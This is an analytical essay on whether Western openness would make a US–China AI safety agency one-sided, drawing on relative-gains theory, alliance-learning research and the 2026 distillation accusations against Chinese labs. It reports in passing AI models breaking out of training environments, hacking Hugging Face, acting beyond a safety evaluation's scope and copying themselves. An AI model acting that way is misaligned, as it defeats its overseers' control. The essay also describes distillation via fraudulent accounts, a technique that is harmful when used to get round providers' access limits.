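# Whether Western openness makes AI safety exchange with China one-sided

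## The complaint of one-sided exchange and the talks it concerns

The United States and China make the world's most capable AI models, and officials in both countries worry that those models could, for example, escape their developers' control or help criminals break into computer systems. The two governments have been talking about such risks since May 2026. A more ambitious idea is a joint agency, a standing international body in which China and Western states would share information on the safety of advanced AI. One American objection is that the West publishes its research freely and China does not, so China would learn more than the West from any exchange.

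Others answer that Chinese companies give away models of a kind that the leading American companies keep to themselves. Both camps believe in an openness asymmetry (a lasting difference in how much of its research, models and safety findings each side lets the other see), but they disagree about which side is more open.

### The American complaint

The argument starts from a difference in how Western and Chinese researchers share their work. Western researchers build careers on publication, post most of their AI papers where anyone can read them, and often attach the code. A team in Hangzhou can read a Californian result the day it appears. Chinese researchers also publish a great deal, but the state can stop them and their employers from disclosing their work. Rules in force since 2021, for instance, require companies in China to report flaws in their software products to the industry ministry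 within two days, and forbid telling any foreigner except the product's maker about an undisclosed flaw.

If one agency brought together people from both systems, identical rules would produce unequal flows of information. Western members would be in the habit of disclosing, and legislators and journalists at home would notice what they held back, while Chinese members would share whatever their government had cleared. The information would also be useful beyond safety, because knowing how to test a powerful model is partly knowing how to get the most out of it. An evaluator who wants to learn whether a model can plan a cyberattack has to draw out its best performance, and the same techniques work for other purposes. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a general view that China is slightly behind at the cutting edge. If that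 view is right, American laboratories also have more that is worth taking.

American legislators have made this argument about science in general. In September 2024, Republicans on two House committees, led by John Moolenaar and Virginia Foxx, argued that federally funded research with Chinese partners had advanced China's military technology, in fields from hypersonic weapons to AI. The same worry recurred in the debate on renewing the US–China Science and Technology Agreement. The legislators had in mind university laboratories and co-written papers, so their argument does not automatically apply to a joint agency for AI safety.

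American officials' statements about AI itself in the autumn of 2026 were close to this complaint but not the same. On 8 September, three government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware. Lim and Kok report that Beijing called the accusation groundless. Because the accusation is about taking what American companies had chosen not to publish, it is not evidence that American openness is the problem.

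Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said in November that he wanted a relationship with China built on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He meant the whole relationship, including trade. Ten days later he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, had written in September that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. These remarks explain why an American might object to knowledge flowing to China, but they do not establish whether a joint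 agency would cause that flow.

### The Chinese complaint

From Beijing, China appears to be the side that shares more. The leading American companies sell closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, if at all, and they turn away Chinese customers. OpenAI cut off API access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, wherever they operate. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, including in the United States.

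The official version of this complaint is more diplomatic. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned, without naming the United States, that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. He offered to share Chinese experience and products with other countries, especially developing ones. Xi Jinping, meeting Donald Trump in November 2026, asked for relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Both governments ask for reciprocity, and each appears to think the other owes it.

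Chinese scholars are blunter. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wants mutual exchange on incident reporting, model evaluation methods and red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points). Cai says China would not accept a passive place in frameworks that Washington defines alone, and objects to treating open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers as security threats. That last objection bears on the American complaint, because a government that took the complaint seriously would probably restrict all three. Cai speaks as an academic, though, and according to the newsletter such views are not government policy.

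George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees the main problem as a "zero sum" American mindset, in which Washington hopes to widen the gap, and that Beijing reads proposals for restraint in that light. Beijing has objected to measures that might stop it catching up. Both complaints therefore have a self-interested side, since China wants to catch up and the United States wants to stay ahead, but that does not make either one false.

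### Degrees of openness

Both complaints can be true because they are about different things. Americans who call the West open are thinking mainly of papers, while Chinese who call China open are thinking mainly of models. A laboratory can release several kinds of material, and each lets an outsider do something different.

| What the laboratory releases | What an outsider can do with it | What the outsider still lacks |
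|---|---|---|
| A paper | Learn the method and the reported results | Details the authors left out, often the ones that made the method work |
| Code | Rerun or adapt the procedure | The data and the trained model |
| Access to a running model | Question it, study its answers, attempt distillation | The parameters, and any version the developer has not released |
| Weights (the trained parameters) | Run, alter and retrain the model, study its inner workings, strip out its safeguards | An account of how the developer made it |
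| Training data | Check what the model learned from and, with enough computing power, try to repeat the training | The failed attempts, and the reasons for the choices |
| Internal test results | See what dangerous abilities or bad behaviour the developer found | The skill of the people who ran the tests |

Laboratories do not follow the order of this table. One may release a model's weights but publish almost nothing about how the model behaved in testing. Another may keep its weights private but publish a long report on its safety evaluations, the structured tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves in unsafe ways. The first is more open to someone who wants to build a product, and the second to someone who wants to know what went wrong in the tests. Weights also allow safety research, because anyone who has them can run new tests without asking permission.

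The distinction between published and withheld information matters more for judging a joint agency. Published information is anything the other side can already obtain lawfully without the agency, such as papers, public code, downloadable weights, and safety reports on a company's website. Withheld information consists of findings their holders have not released, such as test results for unreleased models. Both companies and governments hold such findings. Dylan Welch notes in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* that the Trump administration has set up a pre-release review of frontier models (those among the most capable in existence) that is voluntary, at least in name.

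Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn mainly by working with those who have it. An experienced tester, for example, can often tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because someone set up the test badly. A newcomer will not learn that judgement from reading the tester's report, but might learn it by working alongside the tester for a few months.

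The simplest form of the American complaint overlooks that China already has access to whatever Western laboratories publish, so a joint agency cannot give it away again. The gain that matters is what each side learns from the agency beyond what it would have learned anyway. The complaint therefore has to be that Western members would share more withheld and tacit knowledge than Chinese members, by disclosing more unpublished work or talking more freely in informal conversation. That may well be true. Habits of publication are some evidence for it, but fairly weak evidence, because the companies that publish papers also guard their unreleased models closely and have commercial reasons to keep doing so.

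### The talks of 2026

The official exchange is much more limited than a joint agency. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and neither government's summary of the meetings explicitly mentioned the competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI. His statement, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), includes no agenda. Bessent named one item for it, keeping powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since a meeting in Geneva two years earlier.

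In September the negotiators discussed AI alongside trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. In the proposal, the United States also asked for greater transparency, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), so it was using the talks to seek more disclosure from China.

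Trump and Xi settled the outline in Washington later that week. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is to meet again by November. It also announced a channel between the two governments for "SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the two sides had agreed on the term, but the Chinese State Council's version of the same passage uses "AI" throughout, according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

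Expectations for November were fairly specific. Bessent said on the 10th that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". A person close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been short in September and that concrete matters would come up in the next round, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary proposes that the two sides define a major risk, then agree on which incidents each must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

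The public results fall well short of that. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xinhua's account has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The next day Bessent reported something narrower, an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. Xinhua mentions no separate session of the AI dialogue and no exchange of testing methods. On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next") still listed the next round as due that month. Some of the work may have happened privately. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December,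 at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the arrangements would share

An incident alert discloses a small piece of otherwise withheld information, namely that something has gone wrong with a model, and perhaps which model and how badly. It need not contain weights, code or training data. But public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism depends only on both sides admitting that they share vulnerabilities, not on strategic trust. Earlier hotlines have a poor record, however. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

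Both countries would have had something to report in 2026. Welch's list of that summer's incidents includes OpenAI models breaking out of their training environment and hacking the model platform Hugging Face, and Kimi-K3, a model from China's Moonshot, acting outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation. These incidents became public without any channel. An alert would mainly have brought the news sooner and made an official available to answer questions, which seems unlikely to give either side a lasting technical advantage.

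The complaint applies more strongly to the exchange of testing practices, because good testing depends on tacit knowledge and can involve unpublished results. This exchange also has the least support in official Chinese texts. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list it. Chinese academics do want it, however. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, dismisses a sweeping framework as unrealistic and instead suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation, with joint or parallel exercises. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details. Both sides could safely share such information, but the safer it is to share, the more likely the other side already has it.

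All of this takes place between governments, but companies hold most of the withheld information. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore expects the companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage whatever the governments arrange, and Lim and Kok count the private sector as a missing element. A meaningful joint agency would have to include the laboratories, and no agency that includes both countries' laboratories has ever operated. Any claim about who would learn more from one is therefore partly a forecast. The evidence has to come from what each country already gets from the other, what each still withholds, and earlier attempts to balance scientific exchange.

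## How to work out which side gains from sharing

China can already read what Western laboratories publish, so the gain to estimate is the extra knowledge that a joint agency would bring each side. Some of that gain could come from withheld information and tacit knowledge. An agency could also help members use what is already public, by translating reports or picking out the few papers, among thousands each year, that a tester needs to read.

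### The marginal gain as a formula

A side's gain depends on how much the other side contributes, how much of that it would otherwise have lacked, and how much it manages to use:

gain = C × (1 − p) × a

Here C is the value of what the other side contributes, p is the share of it that the receiving side would have obtained without the agency, and a is the share of the remainder that the receiving side can absorb. It makes sense to count in p only what a side would have found, not everything it could lawfully download. If nobody in Washington has read a public Chinese safety report, an agency that gets a translation to the people who can use it still adds value.

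The numbers in the table are invented. They describe an exchange between an open side, which has already published most of what it knows, and a closed side, which has not.

| | Open side contributes 100 | Closed side contributes 40 | Closed side contributes only 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the receiver could already obtain | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| New to the receiver | 10 | 30 | 3.75 |
| Share of the new material the receiver absorbs | 90% | 50% | 50% |
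| Receiver's gain | 9 | 15 | about 1.9 |

When the closed side contributes 40 units, the open side gains 15 and the closed side gains 9, even though the open side contributes 100 units and is much worse at absorbing what it receives. Most of the open side's units were already available, so it brings only 10 new ones to the agency, while the closed side brings 30. If the closed side contributes only 5 units, the open side gains about 1.9 and the closed side still gains 9. The two sides gain equally when the closed side contributes 24 units.

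What each side contributes to the agency therefore matters more than how open it was beforehand. Past openness weakens the American complaint. If only a quarter of the open side's 100 units had been available beforehand, the closed side would have gained 67.5 units from the same contribution instead of 9. The complaint still makes sense as a prediction that China would contribute very little. Two people could agree on every fact about Western publishing and still disagree about the agency because one expects 40 units from China and the other expects 5.

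The formula could mislead because it assumes that a unit of knowledge is worth the same to both sides, but a testing method is worth more to a side that lacks one. It also assumes that every part of a contribution is equally valuable. Laboratories tend to withhold what they think is most valuable, so if a tenth of a contribution is new, that tenth may be worth more than a tenth of the total.

A side that receives 5 units can also cut its own contribution in response. Reducing it from 100 to about 21 would lower the closed side's gain to 1.9, the same as the open side's, without reducing what the open side learns. This is a credible threat, but to use it fairly, the open side has to know how much the other side is withholding, which is hard to see from outside.

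### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Even in the reversed case, the open side gains 1.9 units from the exchange. An American who regards China as a dangerous rival might still refuse to share, because China gains 9. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains, meaning how much one side benefits compared with its rival. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1979 that states that feel insecure must ask "Who will gain more?", because the one that gains more may use the difference to damage the other.

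Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this into an argument against scholars who thought international institutions could secure cooperation by making it harder to cheat. On Grieco's view, an agency whose members all kept their promises could still fail, because an honest exchange can be a very unequal one. Grieco expressed the idea as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is how much a state values the arrangement overall, V is its own gain, and W is its partner's gain. k is how much the state minds the gap between the two gains. If k is zero, the state considers only its own gain.

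In the reversed example, V is 1.875 and W is 9, so U falls to zero when k is about 0.26. The open side should therefore refuse if it minds a unit of gap more than about a quarter as much as it values a unit of its own learning. That threshold is low, and many members of Congress probably mind the gap more than that. In the original example, the gap favours the open side, which should join whatever its k. The closed side gains 9 while its rival gains 15, so it should refuse if its own k exceeds 1.5. An agency needs both sides, so it could still fail if resolving the American complaint gives China a similar one.

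Grieco described states as "defensive positionalists", which above all fear falling behind, and did not think that all of them want to widen their lead. The difference matters because, as George Chen told Lim and Kok, Beijing suspects Washington of wanting to widen the gap. A balanced exchange could satisfy a government that only wants to avoid falling behind, but it would not satisfy one that wants to pull further ahead.

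Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that the formula is more permissive than Grieco's own words. Grieco wrote that a state will turn down an arrangement if its partners gain relatively more, even at the cost of "large absolute gains". But if a state expects 25 units, its partner expects 60, and k is 0.7, then U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and the state should accept. The formula therefore allows quite lopsided bargains, provided the smaller share is large enough in absolute terms.

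Lieshout's other objection, that Grieco neglects what happens to a state that stays out, matters more for AI safety. A state may hate that an ally gets far more from an alliance and still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. In AI, the common enemy could be a serious accident with a model or an attack by criminals using one. Suppose the agency prevents harm worth 10 units to each side. The gap between them stays the same, but the open side's own gain rises from 1.9 to 11.9, so refusing makes sense only if k exceeds about 1.7. Much of the disagreement over a joint agency may come down to the size of this benefit, since people who think shared disasters are likely can tolerate a much more uneven split of the knowledge than people who think them far-fetched.

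### How much the gap should matter

Grieco's formula does not fix the size of k. According to a 2021 summary on the blog Knowledge Should Be Free, Grieco accepted that states worry less about an ally's larger gain than about an adversary's, and he expected the least cooperation where industrial gains also have military uses. Lieshout adds that the worry should grow as two powers become more equal, because a small gain can then change which of them is ahead. These points suggest that k is high between the United States and China on AI.

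Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) examines why states worry about relative gains. It considers two states that can cooperate for mutual benefit but may later fight. If the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make war worth considering, the state that gained more can use its advantage against the other, and very unequal cooperation breaks down. If the expected losses are too high, the same unequal bargain is safe because the extra gain cannot be used as a weapon. The states have the same basic aims in both cases. A political scientist's teaching post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), concludes from Powell's work that a state's degree of concern about relative gains should be explained rather than assumed.

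If Powell is right, k should vary with the information shared. News that a model has escaped a test environment gives a rival little it could use later, while a technique for drawing out a model's full hacking ability might give it a good deal. k also depends on how long the advantage lasts. AI methods go out of date quickly, which suggests a low k, unless a small lead now makes the next lead easier to get, as some people expect once AI does much of the research. Nobody has measured this, so any figure for k in AI is a guess.

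The same post makes a harsher argument, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, that anything states would seriously fight over is divisible, so a better deal for one side must be a worse deal for the other, as when two people split a dollar. Knowledge is different, because a laboratory that explains its test still has the test. But if Washington mainly values being a year ahead, the comparison holds, because every month that China catches up is a month of that lead lost, however much both sides have learned.

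Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 with a model that Ebina (2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative gains and the dynamics of international negotiation"), sets out briefly. Each state subtracts from its own payoff a fraction, r, of the other's. This is Grieco's formula on a different scale, with r equal to k/(1 + k), so the threshold of 0.26 becomes about 0.21, which is simply 1.875 divided by 9. Snidal showed that concern for relative gains turns an otherwise workable situation into a prisoner's dilemma only when r is high. (In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by refusing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both cooperate.)

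Snidal also found that the problem shrinks as more states take part. In an invented example, eight more countries join the agency, each gaining the same 1.9 units as the open side, and the open side cares equally about its position against all nine others. Its average gap drops from 7.1 to 0.8, and it should refuse only if k exceeds about 2.4. Grieco also thought that more partners would help, so the two largely agree on this point.

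This is less reassuring for a joint agency than it seems. An American official who worries only about China will not average the gap with China and the gap with Denmark, so the threshold returns to 0.26. Snidal accepted that relative gains could still affect the pattern of cooperation where a few states are central, as two are in AI. Mosher (2003) also disputes the general result in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, arguing that it depends on two inaccurate assumptions.

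Ebina's simulations suggest that a strong concern for relative gains may slow agreement without preventing it. Two governments bargain over a policy, starting at 3 on a scale where the best compromise is 0.5. If they care only about their own gains, they reach 1.16 in one round and 0.51 by the seventh. If each subtracts nine-tenths of the other's gain, they are still at 1.07 after ten rounds and need about fifty to reach 0.54. If each subtracts all of it, they never move. The pattern is much the same when one government starts better placed. But governments that care more about relative gains need more rounds and gain less from each, so they have less reason to keep talking, and real governments change before a fiftieth round.

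### Learning from a partner

The last term in the marginal-gain formula, a, is absorptive capacity, a side's ability to find, read, understand and apply what the other makes available. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made the idea famous in a 1990 article on why some companies profit more than others from outside research. They argued that a company can recognise and use new knowledge only if it already knows something related, so research spending both produces a company's own discoveries and helps it exploit other people's. In survey data on American manufacturers, they found that companies' research spending varied with how difficult the relevant outside knowledge was to learn, as the argument predicts.

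Using published research therefore always takes some expertise, even when the paper is free to read. A country with few experienced testers could receive an excellent testing manual and get little from it. The side that is further behind has more to learn, but it may not learn more if it lacks the background. It takes evidence to tell whether Chinese or American researchers are better at using each other's work, and language is only one factor.

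In *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, Gary Hamel (1991) studied what happens when partners are also rivals. He examined nine international business alliances in detail, several of them between Western and Japanese companies. He distinguished between gaining access to a partner's skill, as when one company sells a product that another designs, and internalising it, so that the company can do the work alone. How much a partner internalised depended on three things: intent, or whether it had set out to learn; transparency, or how easily it could see into the other company's work; and receptivity, or whether its own people were able and willing to learn. Receptivity is close to what Cohen and Levinthal meant by absorptive capacity.

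The results are the best support in this literature for the American complaint. Japanese partners more often entered an alliance to learn, while Western partners more often wanted to avoid development costs. Western companies also tended to be more transparent, often unintentionally, because their engineers talked freely and few of their staff could follow a conversation in Japanese. Partners that had signed the same contract learned different amounts, and Hamel concluded that how they worked together day to day could matter more than the alliance's legal structure. The partner that learned faster also came to need the other less, which gave it more bargaining power. An alliance could therefore last without succeeding, or end early because one side had learned what it wanted.

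Hamel found that the weaker partner did not always win, because a learner too far behind in skill could not work out the steps between what it knew and what its partner knew. He studied nine alliances, which is too few to show how common any of this is. *Strategic alliances and knowledge* (2014), a review of later research, reports that a large body of work confirms that knowledge flows between allied companies, and lists Hamel among those who stress how hard the learning is.

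*The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (1998) describes the dilemma this creates for both partners. A "good partner" shares freely and invites exploitation. If both partners instead try to win a "race to learn", each holds back, and there is less for either to learn. In the marginal-gain formula, one side's efforts to raise its own *a* can lead the other to reduce *C*.

These findings only partly apply to a joint agency. Intent and receptivity probably carry over best, because a government can send people with instructions to learn, or can send diplomats who would not recognise a useful result. Transparency depends more on how the agency is designed. The engineers Hamel studied worked on shared products for years and met their partners' staff constantly. Joint tests run by mixed teams would allow much more of that contact than an exchange of written incident reports. Governments also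 learn less easily than companies, because what an American official learns at a meeting still has to reach the laboratories. China may find that step easier if its officials and companies work more closely together.

Companies in an alliance also compete for the same customers, so one partner's new skill often costs the other money. Safety knowledge is different to the extent that American computer systems are also safer when a Chinese laboratory learns to contain its models. Hamel's findings apply most directly to skills that would help a rival build a stronger model, and much less to skills that would only prevent accidents.

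## What China obtains from Western papers, code and models

Chinese laboratories already learn from Western ones by reading their papers, running their code and querying their models over the internet. In the marginal-gain formula, what they learn this way counts towards p, the share that China would have obtained without a joint agency.

### Papers and code

Chinese technical reports often credit the Western work behind a model. The clearest early case is Llama, a family of open-weight models that Meta began releasing in February 2023. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in January 2024 that the detailed design of their first large language model largely followed Llama's, although they changed the number of layers and some training settings. Alibaba's researchers had similarly credited Llama in their September 2023 report on the first Qwen models. DeepSeek also used techniques that American groups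 had published with code. Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's ZeRO spread the training of a large model over many chips, and Stanford's FlashAttention speeds up one of the most computationally demanding parts of the calculation.

These credits understate the borrowing because not everyone gives them. When the Beijing start-up 01.AI released its Yi model in November 2023, outside developers noticed that it had Llama's structure with two components renamed. The company agreed to restore the original names.

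Later Chinese reports rely more on Chinese inventions. By the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, DeepSeek had replaced two main parts of the Llama design with its own, though it still credited researchers at Meta with the idea of training a model to predict several words ahead instead of one.

Western ideas can now reach Chinese companies quickly, as happened with Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data). Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, and several collaborators published Muon in late 2024, in a blog post with code, after trying it on small models. In February 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot reported that two changes made it work on larger models, with about half the computing power of the usual method. That July, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a further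 version of Muon. Moonshot published its changes too, so Western laboratories could use the improved version.

For research like this, p must be close to 1, and the leading Chinese laboratories clearly have the absorptive capacity to use it. But little of it came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which make their money by selling access to closed models. Most came from universities, independent researchers and companies that earn their money in other ways. The American complaint is fairly accurate about those groups, but less accurate about the laboratories whose knowledge a joint agency would most need.

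### Safety research

Western laboratories and institutes also publish a lot of safety research, and Chinese researchers have adapted much of it. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to make a model helpful and well behaved. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the idea in 2017, and Anthropic released a large set of such comparisons in 2022.

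A group at Peking University modified the method in 2023 and called the result Safe RLHF. Its members asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained one model to predict the first (R) and another to predict the second (H). The main model learns to

maximise the average of R, while keeping the average of H at or below a limit d

With a single combined score, a very helpful answer can make up for a harmful one, and the separate limit is meant to stop this. The group tested the method on Alpaca, a Stanford model derived from Llama, and released its own code and data.

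Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai used Western tests to challenge OpenAI's and Google's finding that their models posed a low risk of copying themselves without human help. In December 2024 the Fudan team said it had followed the companies' methodology with two weaker open-weight models, and that Llama 3.1 70B had made working copies of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The result partly reflects the team's set-up, which connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands. Still, the researchers could dispute the American finding only because the companies had described what they tested.

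Chinese laboratories have borrowed benchmarks and policies as well. The safety section of DeepSeek's R1 paper, published in Nature in September 2025, includes scores on HarmBench, a test by American researchers, and on hostile prompts that Anthropic had released. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI published a framework that sets warning levels and absolute limits for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had published a policy with similar thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed, so the two Chinese organisations had several examples to work from.

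The UK's AI Security Institute has offered Inspect, its software for running safety evaluations, for free since May 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, decides which tools the model may use and sets the scoring rules. Inspect then runs and records the test. Anyone in China can download and alter the software. Users do not have to identify themselves, so it is hard to say how widely Chinese testers rely on it.

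A system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, usually gives the results of safety tests but seldom everything another team would need to repeat them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is unusually detailed about attacks on the company's models, yet it includes only a small sample of the techniques Anthropic saw. Anthropic shared further intelligence with the authorities and industry partners. American laboratories therefore already exchange information about some safety problems privately, without China.

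### How distillation works

Chinese laboratories also train their models on the answers of models whose weights they cannot download, a technique called distillation. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google named it in 2015, and every large laboratory uses it to make small, cheap versions of its own models. In March 2023 a Stanford group showed that distillation could be cheap. The group collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to turn the smallest Llama model into Alpaca, a passable assistant.

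To distil a rival's model, a laboratory first writes prompts that require the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty software. It sends them to the rival's model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad ones, which is fairly easy in programming because the laboratory can automatically test whether the code works by running it. It trains its own model, the student, on the rest.

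The student learns by imitation. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. It learns more if the saved answers include the teacher's reasoning, because it can then imitate the intermediate steps. American companies often show customers only a summary of that reasoning, partly for this reason.

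A teacher can also grade several of the student's attempts at a task, and further training then makes the better ones more likely. Neither method gives the student's developer the teacher's weights, training data or safety test results.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model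 during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's September figures were much larger and covered more companies. The daily averages below are simple divisions of its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
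| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February total in just over four hours. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It accused MiniMax of using a shell company to resell access to American models and collect the resulting conversations.

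Moonshot and DeepSeek have also been accused of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own. If this is true, information also flowed from China to the West. Anthropic says it received surveillance footage from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and who thought a Moonshot model was analysing it.

OpenAI has made similar charges but published fewer numbers. On 12 February it told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. After Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September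 OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

The American agencies made the strongest accusation in their advisory of 8 September. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy and said Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models.

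Chinese officials have denied the distillation accusations while also defending the practice, and the two answers are hard to reconcile. In July the Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that in September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*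 (2026). The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026) reports that Beijing has also accused American companies of training on Chinese data.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers had answered an earlier version of the charge by telling Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They accepted that R1's underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI.

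### How much ability moved

Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much their models owe to distillation. In February Anthropic wrote that recent Chinese advances depended on it "in significant part". But Anthropic campaigns for controls on chip exports to China, and in the same post it used distillation to explain why Chinese progress does not mean that the controls have failed. It therefore has an interest in a high estimate, while the Chinese companies have an interest in a low one.

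Some of the best public evidence that distillation can transfer a lot of capability comes from DeepSeek. In the R1 paper, its researchers trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 47% for the same model after extensive reinforcement learning without R1's examples. Anthropic's counts of exchanges for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek are many times 800,000, and Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies harvested. But DeepSeek's smaller models started out much weaker than R1 and were trained on its full reasoning. A laboratory that already has a strong model, and has access to only part of the other model's reasoning, should gain less.

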